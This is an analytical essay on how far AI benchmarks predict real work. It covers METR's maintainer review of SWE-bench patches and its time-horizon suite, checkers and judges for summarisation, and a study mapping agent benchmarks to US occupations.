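Tests are only part of how a project decides whether to accept a change. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers from three of the 12 SWE-bench Verified repositories judge agents' solutions to the benchmark's tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, covering 95 issues and five models from mid-2024 to late 2025. They reviewed every patch that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

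The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68%, though all had been good enough for the project at the time. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%.

On average, the models passed the tests on 56% of the issues. After the adjustment, maintainers would have merged patches for slightly under a third, a gap of 24 percentage points (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, they would have merged patches for about a fifth, a gap of 35 points.

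The adjusted figure's standard error is too small because METR doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 human patches, the true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, so the adjusted acceptance rate could range from about 25% to nearly 40%. Even the upper end is far below 56%, so the main finding still holds.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The last two reasons are the most worrying because these patches had passed the tests meant to catch such failures. Style problems are easier to correct. METR points out that each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise the change after a review, and it does not claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches.

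METR helped the agents by removing leftover debugging files and telling maintainers to ignore missing tests, though many projects would require them. The study may also have hurt the agents, because the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the original fixes. METR also found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result is much weaker. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that were the best at their release.

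The findings of METR's study and OpenAI's audit can both be true. OpenAI found many tests that reject correct work, while METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid one for only one issue. A test can be faulty even if the patches it rejected were wrong, and most of the failed patches METR reviewed may have been wrong. With only 27 issues, the true share of issues with a valid failed patch could also be as high as 19%. The same benchmark can be too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others.

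An earlier METR comparison covered 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the results. Its human solutions changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the newer study. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result rather than only what a program can score. For a team that wants changes it can merge, the test score is the wrong outcome to weight, even if the tasks closely match its work.

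### Very few long tasks

Few suites show the effect of a thin stratum as clearly as METR's own. METR built it to estimate an agent's *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the agent succeeds half the time. It fits a curve of this form to the agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

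*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) divides the original suite of 170 tasks into three groups. Sixty-six are single steps that take less than a minute, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 involve software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity or general reasoning, and an agent can do them all from a command line. The last seven are research-engineering problems that take about eight hours each. The suite therefore covers a good range of terminal work, with many more short tasks than long ones.

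In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Only five take 16 hours or longer.

If an agent solved three of those five long tasks, its success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. METR runs each task six times, but that is less informative than running thirty different tasks, because repeated runs of the same task often give the same result. On tasks of about two hours, for example, GPT-5 passed every run of roughly a third of the tasks and failed every run of another third.

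The curve doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the five tasks each take 20 hours and β is 0.8. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would pass 2.3 of them on average, and one with a 64-hour horizon would pass 3.6. A fourfold difference in the estimated horizon therefore corresponds to a difference of about one task passed. The 26 tasks of 8 to 16 hours provide more information, but only if success keeps falling along the same curve for longer tasks.

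Short tasks can't make up for this. According to the LessWrong post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of the 82 tasks that take less than four minutes, so they add almost nothing to the estimate of its horizon. If all tasks discriminate equally, the earlier formula for a probe's information implies that the 82 together provide about as much as six tasks that the agent has an even chance of passing.

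METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated in its February progress report, and in May it added a notice to its published chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Replying to the post, a METR researcher agreed that Opus 4.6's true horizon was too long for the suite to measure accurately. The researcher added that differences between models are usually more reliable than the wide error bars suggest, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects every model.

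The obvious remedy is to write more long tasks, but skilled people need days to complete each one and establish how long it takes. METR and Epoch tried another approach with MirrorCode, in which agents reimplement existing programs. According to the METR researcher, these tasks were less representative than those already in the suite, and models had partly saturated them before development ended. A deeper difficulty, according to another reply in the same discussion, is that most jobs of more than 16 hours aren't self-contained. Selecting only the self-contained ones would fill the gap in length with atypical long tasks.

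### How the tasks differ from real work

Length isn't the only respect in which the suite is thin. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* lists five ways in which its tasks differ from real ones:

- A program scores every task, so there is less room for open-ended problems and value judgements.
- The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents.
- Few tasks require it to use a limited resource carefully.
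- Few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The environment seldom changes unless the agent changes it.

METR also rated how "messy" the tasks were by these and similar measures. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. This is some reason to trust the trend in performance more than the level. The evidence is limited, though, because a suite built for automatic scoring has no really messy tasks.

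Familiarity with a project can also greatly affect how long a task takes. In a small study, METR timed its own maintainers and outside contractors on five real issues from an internal repository. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before it could be merged.

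METR mostly uses contractors' times to measure task length, and on five issues contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If that ratio held at another company, a job that takes its maintainers half an hour would count as two and a half to nine hours on METR's scale, and an agent with a two-hour horizon might well fail it. Five issues are too few to establish the ratio, but a manager who compares an agent's horizon with the length of an employee's tasks could seriously overestimate what the agent can do.

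Horizons also vary by kind of work. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports that they were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent must operate a computer by looking at the screen. A horizon from the software suite therefore can't support a claim about a developer's whole day if part of it involves clicking through a visual interface.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that automatic scoring selects for clear-cut tasks and makes forecasts from benchmarks too optimistic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI, where the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's results would predict. Measuring time differently could explain a difference in level more easily than a difference in growth. But a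 company's internal tasks can get harder as its staff give more difficult work to better agents, which would also slow the measured growth.

METR has since widened its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

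These tasks cover kinds of work that automatic scoring had excluded, including design. They also bring back the problem of the checker, because whether a design is judged useful depends on who judges it. METR's staff are well placed to judge an evaluation they might use themselves, but their judgment is less informative about whether a model could design a payment system for a bank.

### What each suite can support

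A good result on any of these suites supports a narrower claim than "this agent can code". The claims in the table are justified only if the tester has dealt with faulty tests and exposure.

| Suite | A good result supports the claim that the agent can | It is weak evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Write a short function from a complete description | Any work in existing code |
| SWE-bench Verified | Make small, clearly described repairs in well-known Python projects | Other languages, private code and changes that maintainers would accept |
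| SWE-bench Pro, public set | Make larger, fully specified changes in four languages | Small fixes, vague requests and private code |
| *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench*, coding tasks | Turn a colleague's brief message into a working change | Asking for clarification, and workloads unlike those of Tencent's users |
| METR's 228-task suite | Complete self-contained technical tasks of up to several hours | Tasks of over 16 hours, teamwork and jobs that depend on knowing the project |

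A team that wants to know whether an agent can maintain the team's software would do better to follow METR's merge study than any of the five. It could give the agent recently closed issues from its own projects and ask its maintainers to review the agent's changes, mixed in with human ones, without being told who wrote each. These tasks would cover the team's languages, conventions and unclear requests in roughly the right proportions, but would miss jobs that nobody recorded as an issue.

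The team couldn't use the rule of 59 passes in a row, because even good human changes would fail it. At the 68% acceptance rate that METR found, a run of 59 would practically never happen. The team would have to compare the agent's acceptance rate with the rate for people, and estimating the difference to within ten percentage points would take about 170 reviews of agent changes and 170 of human changes. Few teams close that many comparable issues in a quarter, and maintainers would have to read every patch.

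## How well do summarisation benchmarks serve as probes?

A programmer can run a repair against tests, but a summary has no equivalent test. Two lawyers can summarise the same contract in different words, choose different details and both do a good job. A summarisation battery therefore has to match the user's work in two ways. Its source documents have to resemble the ones the agent will receive, and its checker has to reward what the reader needs from a summary. At least five factors matter:

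| Factor | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Source length | A news story | A court file as long as several novels |
| Genre | News, which usually puts the main facts first | A contract whose definitions are far from the clauses that use them |
| Number of documents | One | Dozens that overlap or conflict |
| Reader's purpose | A general overview | "What does the tenant have to do?" |
| Cost of an error | A missing quotation | A missing allergy or a reversed obligation |

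The right summary of a document can depend on the reader's purpose. *What to Read in a Contract?* (2022) sets the task of picking out the important obligations, entitlements and prohibitions for one party at a time. A landlord and a tenant need different summaries of the same lease, and a checker with a single reference summary would score one of those summaries lower.

### News articles and word overlap

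Early benchmarks mostly used news. CNN/DailyMail pairs each article with several sentences of highlights, and XSum pairs each with a one-sentence summary. In both, the model summarises one short document without being told what the summary is for. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) adds that many models have probably been trained on both.

The usual checker was ROUGE, which *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) describes as a count of the overlap with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of consecutive words:

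score = 2 × shared items / (items in the summary + items in the reference)

ROUGE-L applies the same formula to the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Suppose the contract summariser from the opening example writes ten fluent sentences that cover every clause. For one of those sentences, the reference summary has "The supplier will indemnify the customer for defects, up to $2 million." The table compares two versions of that sentence.

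| Agent's sentence | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer will indemnify the supplier for defects, up to $2 million. | 100% | 82% | 83% |
| For claims over faulty goods, the supplier covers the customer, but never beyond $2 million. | 52% | 24% | 44% |

The first sentence makes the wrong party pay, and the second is correct. ROUGE strongly prefers the first.

When *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) planted an error in every sentence of its reference summaries, ROUGE-L scores hardly fell. BERTScore, which compares words by their learned representations instead of their spelling, hardly fell either. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes earlier work in which ROUGE sometimes scored summaries higher when they contained more errors.

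Better tasks don't help if the scoring method stays the same. Summaries in QMSum answer questions about meeting transcripts, and those in SQuALITY answer questions about short stories, so each summary has a purpose. But *ReSUM* (2026) scores its summaries on both benchmarks with ROUGE, BERTScore and similar measures.

### Checking a summary against its source

Factual-consistency checkers compare the summary with the source document instead of a reference summary. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes the most direct kind, which turns each text into triples of subject, relation and object. If the software extracts the triples correctly, this would catch the swap, because (customer, indemnifies, supplier) doesn't match (supplier, indemnifies, customer).

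Another kind generates questions from the summary and compares their answers in the two texts. It catches the swap only if it includes a question like "Who pays for defects?", because "What is the cap?" has the same answer in both. A third kind uses an entailment model, which predicts whether a sentence follows from a passage.

A checker that recognises the reversed sentence may still pass the summary. If it averages over ten sentences, one false sentence leaves a score of 90%, whereas requiring every sentence to be true gives zero. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) uses averaging, which is common for long documents. It also scores each sentence against several passages and keeps the best match. In a contract with mutual indemnities, the reversed sentence could match the clause in which the customer covers the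 supplier for something else.

Averaging also makes scores easy to inflate. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found that adding random true sentences from the source to a faulty summary often raised its score as much as correcting the fault did. Adding ten such sentences to the contract summary would raise its score from 90% to 95%.

Human labels may not expose this problem. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied four benchmarks in which people had labelled whole summaries as faithful or not. In 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark, all five language models used as judges flagged at least one sentence. An annotator checked 78 flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were false. A checker that agrees closely with such labels may have learned to pass summaries that contain a single error, which is dangerous if that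 error reverses an indemnity.

Checkers can also reject correct summaries. Mujahid and colleagues rewrote summaries in seven ways meant to preserve their meaning, then scored them with six checkers. Some of the rewrites changed the scores of all six. On court judgments, one checker's scores fell for nearly every kind of rewriting, and another's fell sharply for paraphrases. A good result on news therefore doesn't establish that a checker works on legal text.

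Many testers now use a general language model as the judge, and what they show it can matter more than which model they choose. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three judges on a collection of factual-consistency benchmarks. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty texts a judge flags and the share of sound texts it leaves alone. The best judge scored 0.587 without the source, where chance is 0.5, while the worst scored 0.775 with it. On news, also showing the judges a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision gained from seeing the article, probably because good summaries often differ from the reference.

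Kumar and colleagues also found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of its ability to find errors. Long contracts would then take less work to check, but the passage closest in wording to a clause may not include the definition that changes the clause's meaning.

The swapped summary would probably fare as follows:

| Checker | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
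| ROUGE with a reference summary | Pass | Nearly all the words match |
| Judge that sees only the summary | Pass | The sentence is plausible and fluent |
| List of clauses that the summary must mention | Pass | It mentions every clause |
| Average of sentence-by-sentence checks | Pass, unless the pass mark is above 90% | Nine of ten sentences are true |
| Judge that sees the contract and must approve every sentence | Fail, if it reads the parties correctly | One sentence contradicts the contract |
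| Questions about who covers whom, for what and up to what limit | Fail | The answer names the wrong party |

### Planting errors to test the checker

A tester can swap the parties to find out whether a checker detects the error. *BUMP* (2022) uses pairs of news summaries in which the second has one planted error of a known type. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) used a program to generate errors, for instance by replacing a name in a sentence with another from the source. Applied carelessly to the contract, that method would produce "The customer will indemnify the customer", which a checker could reject without reading the contract. To avoid this, the tester has to exchange both names.

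Omissions are harder to plant and to detect. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues made 500 pairs of notes on medical consultations. The notes in each pair were identical except that one omitted, added or altered a fact. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower, where random guessing would give 0.5. Eight judge designs did so at rates of 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

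Asking "Is anything missing?" gives the judge no text to examine. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. That is still a poor checker for a single note, but planted errors let a tester correct the average. If *d* is the share of flawed notes that the checker flags, *f* the share of sound notes that it flags and *F* the share of all notes that it flags, the true share of flawed notes is

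*r* = (*F* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

If 30% of an agent's notes had omissions, this checker would flag about 15% of all the notes, and the formula would correct that figure to 30%. But the correction works only if real omissions are as easy to detect as planted ones. If the checker caught only 25% of the real omissions, the formula would give 18% instead of 30%.

Clinical notes repeat facts, and 44% of Fox and colleagues' attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Their two best methods both failed on omissions where a restatement remained under another heading. *PlainQAFact* (2025) also warns that errors written by a model can contain detectable artefacts, which would make them easier to find than real errors.

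Planted errors also cover only the types someone chose to plant. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) plants discrepancies in contracts, and its categories of legal contradiction are ambiguity, omission, misused terms, structural flaws and inconsistent time limits. A checker could catch all of these and still miss every indemnity assigned to the wrong party.

### Planting facts to test the agent

The tester needs a different probe to find out whether the agent itself swaps the parties. The tester can write two contracts that differ only in who covers whom for defects, have the agent summarise each in a separate session, and check whether each summary correctly states who pays and up to what limit. The agent passes only if both summaries are right on both points.

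This pairing catches an agent that writes the usual arrangement without reading the clause. If it always writes that the supplier pays, it gets half the individual summaries right but fails every pair. An agent that correctly identifies who pays 95% of the time, with independent errors, passes about 90% of pairs.

The answer is definite and easy to check, so a company can generate hundreds of these pairs with different names, caps and layouts. But they would not show whether an agent confuses which party may end the contract. A lawyer who reads a random sample of real summaries can find errors like that, and the company can then turn each new type into a planted probe.

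### Long documents and other genres

The best recent suites cover much more than news. Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those by five frontier models from early 2026. The source texts were Chinese fiction, popular science, groups of news articles, recorded academic talks and EU law in 24 languages. Human annotators ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. They rated human summaries as more informative and faithful, but found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent. A single preference score would mix these qualities, so a buyer who needs accuracy could end up choosing a model for its coherence.

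What counts as an error depends on the genre too. In the popular-science task, writers are encouraged to explain technical terms, so the human summaries include facts from outside the source. When Liu and colleagues checked only against the source, the human summaries scored below the models' average. Their scores recovered when the checkers could consult outside evidence. A contract summary, by contrast, should usually be checked only against the source.

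*GAVEL* (2026) is the most informative suite for very long legal documents. Dou, Mamut and Xu took 100 US civil rights cases with summaries written by legal experts. There are 20 cases at each of five lengths, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A judge extracts 26 types of fact, such as the filing date, the remedy sought and the terms of any settlement, from the model's summary and the expert's, then compares the two sets. The overall score also includes facts outside the list and writing style, which has a weight of 10%.

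| Model | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.8 | 55.6 | 56.7 | 51.0 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.4 | 55.4 | 54.6 | 48.1 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5 | 50.4 | 53.8 | 51.4 | 51.5 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.7 | 46.1 | 44.9 | 38.3 | 32.3 |

Most models do worse on longer cases, though GPT-5 doesn't. Gemma's scores drop partly because Dou and colleagues shortened the longest files to fit its input limit. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

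On the 26 types of fact, Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries contained 55% of the facts in the experts' summaries, and 67% of the facts in Gemini's summaries matched the experts'. Dou and colleagues conclude that models omit more than they invent. The evidence for omission is strong, but the 67% figure doesn't measure invention, because a true fact that the expert left out also counts as a mismatch.

The average also hides poor scores on settlement terms, which appeared in only eight of the 100 cases. Gemini scored 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 out of 1 on the three settlement items, but these barely affect the total because the scoring gives more weight to items with more values. A client may care about the settlement more than anything else in the file. *ContractEval* (2025) tests contracts directly, across 41 categories of legal risk, but the task is to find the relevant clause, so an agent could find every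 indemnity and still misstate who indemnifies whom in a summary.

Error rates from products in use are available for medical notes. Fox and colleagues report a companion audit in which 31% of 565 notes by three commercial AI scribes had at least one verified failure. Such rates depend heavily on how errors are defined. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), the hallucination rate on 100 consultations was 35.2% when the judge's criteria allowed no clinical inference and 9.1% when they allowed it, close to the human annotators' 10.4%.

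### Expert rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of things a good answer must do, often with weights. An expert can record what matters in a particular document once, and a model can then apply the list to any number of summaries. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians write rubrics for 823 medical cases. Each clinician compared three to five notes on a case, chose the best and the worst, and wrote criteria that explained the choice. The team accepted a rubric only if the model that applied it scored the best note above the worst in all three runs. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed.

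This is a sensible test, but a rubric can pass it and still give a high score to an otherwise good note with a serious error. The score is a weighted average, and the median rubric has five criteria. If these were weighted equally, a contract summary that failed only the criterion on indemnities would score 80%. The rubric needs a veto for such errors, so that a summary that names the wrong party fails regardless of the other criteria.

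Experts don't always agree on what belongs in a rubric. When Shah and colleagues ranked the same notes using two clinicians' rubrics, the rank correlation was only about 0.4, partly because later versions of the system scored so high that the notes' scores barely differed. In those later rounds, rubrics written by a model agreed with the clinicians' rubrics about as well as the clinicians' agreed with one another, and cost roughly a thousandth as much.

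Agreement depends on the question. *OmitEHR* (2026) asked two clinicians whether each of 250 candidate omissions from clinical summaries was a real one. They agreed on 72%, but given how often each said yes, they would have agreed on 51% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement they achieved:

κ = (0.72 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.43

Models and experts agree better on whether a given fact appears in a summary. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a jury of ten models reached a kappa of 0.81 with the majority vote of seven physicians on one system's summaries, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. On the broader legal tasks of *LexRubric* (2026), a model judge and lawyers agreed on 79% of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.59. A model can therefore do much of the checking for listed facts, but experts should decide which facts to list.

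Even then, a model judge may be too lenient about legal meaning. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) found that two lawyers applied its rubrics very consistently, while the model judge sometimes accepted a similar but different legal concept. A rubric item for the contract should therefore specify the payer, the party protected, the type of claim and the cap, rather than just say that the summary "explains the indemnity".

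Judges can show high agreement and still be wrong. When *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified the wording of a summarisation rubric, model judges agreed more with one another but not detectably more with experts. *CourtPressGER* (2025), which turns German court rulings into press releases, reports a correlation of 0.94 between a judge's scores and human rankings of ten systems. That supports using the judge to choose a system, but it is weaker evidence that the judge can pass or fail one document, because errors on individual documents partly cancel out in each system's average.

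Expert review is slow. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), Lozano, Ihara and colleagues report that specialists took over 120 hours to make 200 assessments of short literature summaries, or about 36 minutes each. At that pace, reviewing the 59 summaries needed to support a 95% success rate would take 35 hours for each stratum. The specialists also valued things the rubric didn't score, such as the quality of references and how well a summary combined its sources.

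A law firm could keep costs down by having its lawyers write the rubrics and a model apply them. The lawyers would then read a random sample of the summaries in full, including some the model had passed. The sample would also include a few summaries in which the parties had been deliberately swapped, to check that the lawyers were still catching reversals.

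## How well do existing benchmark suites match the work people do?

As a group, agent benchmarks match paid work poorly. They contain far more programming than most people do and very little management or law. The best evidence comes from *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. It compares 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, against all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. The benchmarks include SWE-bench, GAIA, TravelPlanner and AppWorld.

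### From a benchmark task to an occupation

The comparison relies on O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. Wang and colleagues arranged its contents into two trees. The domain tree starts with 23 job families, such as business and financial operations. These divide into occupations and then tasks, such as preparing adjusting journal entries. The skill tree divides four broad categories into 41 work activities, such as getting information.

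GPT-5 assigned each benchmark task to every branch of the domain and skill trees that fit, so one task could count towards several domains. It placed 91% of the tasks in the domain tree and about 95% in the skill tree. People who checked a sample agreed with roughly nine in ten of its choices. Most disagreements involved vague tasks, such as building a music recommendation system, which could count as media work or computing.

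For the labour market, the team took the number of workers in each occupation and their median salary from 2024 government statistics. Multiplying the two gives a domain's weight in pay. For a skill, the team used O\*NET's ratings of how important the skill is in each occupation:

effective employment = Σ (workers in the occupation × importance of the skill)

To save money, Wang and colleagues mapped only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. They drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in small batches until new batches added little coverage. This is a sensible way to find out which kinds of work a benchmark contains, but it changes each benchmark's share of the total. ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop hold 68% of all the tasks but only 14% of the mapped ones. The study's percentages therefore give small benchmarks much more weight than their share of all the tasks.

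### Where the tasks are and where the jobs are

Computing and mathematics, which here mostly means programming, has by far the most benchmark tasks. Wang and colleagues put its share of US employment at 7.6%. Work in three other domains is also done mostly on computers, but those domains have hardly any benchmark tasks.

| Domain | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
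| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The percentages in the last column are out of 19,179, presumably because most tasks count in more than one domain, so legal work's 0.3% is about 58 tasks. The scheduling company needed 59 straight passes to support a 95% success rate in one stratum. The legal tasks sampled from all 43 benchmarks therefore wouldn't quite be enough to support that rate for one kind of legal work.

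Pay doesn't explain which kinds of work the benchmarks cover. Management accounts for a great deal of pay and personal care pays badly, yet both have few benchmark tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmark builders favour work that is easy to describe in words and easy to check. This seems right, and it is also why a lawyer writing probes to a deadline writes mostly about short clauses.

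The tasks concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers. According to the paper, these together cover less than 5% of employment, though its separate figures, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%. Interacting with other people is part of almost every job but appears in very few tasks. The scheduling suites have the same gap, since colleagues appear in them only as calendar entries.

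The study's coverage figures look better, at 56.5% of the domain tree and 85.4% of the skill tree. But every domain figure is a multiple of 1/23, so 56.5% seems to mean that 13 of the 23 job families have at least one task, and a family with a single task would count as much as computing. By this measure, GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, covers eleven families with 220 tasks, while SWE-bench covers three with 2,294.

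### Coverage, realism and granular evaluation

Wang and colleagues propose three principles for better benchmarks. The first is *coverage*, meaning that builders should either add tasks in neglected digital domains, such as management and law, or spread tasks widely across domains and skills.

The second is *realism*. A task can belong to an occupation and still leave out most of what makes the work hard. In the sample, 27% of tasks needed only one skill, and 8.5% involved more than three domains. Tasks written by people, such as those in GDPval, tended to combine more domains and skills than automatically generated ones. The study recommends that builders who have to generate tasks start from realistic combinations of domains and skills instead of abstract templates.

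The third principle, *granular evaluation*, means reporting more than success on the whole task. The study divides the record of an agent's run into steps with a clear purpose, such as adjusting the fonts in a title, and counts the smallest steps to measure complexity. An agent's autonomy level is

autonomy = max { *k* : SR(*k*) ≥ *H* }

where SR(*k*) is its success rate on work of complexity *k* and *H* is the rate the user requires. If a job is above that level, the user can split it into simpler parts. Someone who needs 80% success on a machine-learning program, for example, might give the agent one loop of the program at a time.

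This is more useful than an average, because success falls sharply with complexity even in software engineering. But the formula takes the highest level that meets the requirement, so an agent that fails at five and six steps but passes the only nine-step task would get a level of nine. Wang and colleagues say the success rate should hold with statistical confidence, which would rule out that case, but few domains have enough complex tasks to establish that confidence. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks have no more than six steps.

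### How benchmark builders choose tasks

A much larger review also suggests that convenience affects how benchmark tasks are chosen. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Many of the benchmarks combined several ways of choosing tasks.

| Sampling method | How the builder chooses | Used at least in part | Used alone |
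|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Defines a task space and deliberately picks items from it | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | Takes items that meet stated rules from a larger set | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | Takes data that is easy to get | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random | Defines a task space and draws from it at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

Convenience sampling can introduce a bias the builder didn't choose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a benchmark that reuses those questions can't predict how a model handles larger numbers.

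Random sampling avoids this, but only within the pool that the builder defined. One benchmark in the review uses random samples from a database of research papers to test whether models can rewrite informal text as academic prose. The samples may represent the database well, but they don't show what writers ask for help with. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

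These percentages are approximate, because two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out everything published after 2024, so it may not describe newer benchmarks well.

### What a list of occupations leaves out

A builder could remove the mismatch with employment by sampling tasks in proportion to it. The sample would still represent work only roughly, because O\*NET's importance ratings don't measure how often people do a task or how long it takes. Wang and colleagues call their skill figures approximations for this reason. Coverage of physical work is also weak, since they found only two suitable robotics benchmarks, and many robotics instructions are as simple as "pick up trash".

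The list's entries can also be too general. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, decided against using O\*NET to classify freelance projects. Even its most detailed activities include "Retrieve information from electronic sources", which a benchmark could cover with one web search. Its occupations also describe the ongoing duties of long-term employees, which are a poor guide to a self-contained job such as designing a logo.

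Matching requests to O\*NET tasks can place them under the wrong occupation. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, matched chatbot conversations to these tasks and found more use in protective services than Anthropic had found in a similar study. They attribute the difference to translation, which O\*NET lists among protective-service tasks. Many of the people asking for translations probably had other jobs.

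Even a complete list, if one were possible, would describe the whole economy rather than any particular employer. The fact that 7.6% of Americans work in computing is no reason for a law firm to devote 7.6% of its battery to it. Employment figures are useful for finding neglected fields, but the firm still has to base its weights on its own work.

### Five other places to find tasks

Benchmark builders without a record of the work they want to test have tried other starting points. GDPval takes its tasks from occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Mazeika and colleagues collected completed freelance projects. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) began with a survey of which duties workers would like AI to take over. Somerstep and colleagues looked at what people already ask chatbots to do. *DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt tasks from user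 sessions on DuMate, a commercial agent platform.

| Suite | Size | Best result | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | GPT-5.4, 83.0% | Results that tie with or beat an expert's |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects | Manus, 2.5% | Projects completed at least as well as by the freelancer |
| JobBench, main set | 65 of 130 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7, 45.9% | Weighted share of rubrics passed |
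| Open Source Economic Index | Almost 5,000 scenarios in 9 occupations | Kimi K2.5, about 60% | Required tool calls made correctly |
| DuMateBench | 200 tasks | DuMate with Claude Opus 4.8, 85.5% | 30% checklist, 70% judged quality |

The GDPval score is OpenAI's own figure, which Li and colleagues quote. The Remote Labor Index result dates from October 2025 and the others from 2026, but none includes the strongest models of autumn 2026. The percentages measure different things, so they can't be ranked.

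**Economic value.** A sector's contribution to GDP doesn't show how often its workers do each task or how messy their materials are. Li and colleagues compare GDPval's task for reporters with the survey of workers. The task supplies a packet of sources and requires an edited article, but reporters most wanted help checking facts across sources, which they do before such a packet exists. Li's team is promoting a rival benchmark and may have picked a favourable example, but the task does leave out fact-checking. An agent could edit assembled material well and still be poor at finding errors in it.

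Mazeika and colleagues bought most of their projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, at an average price of $41. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. The freelancers chose which past work to sell and probably left out jobs that went badly.

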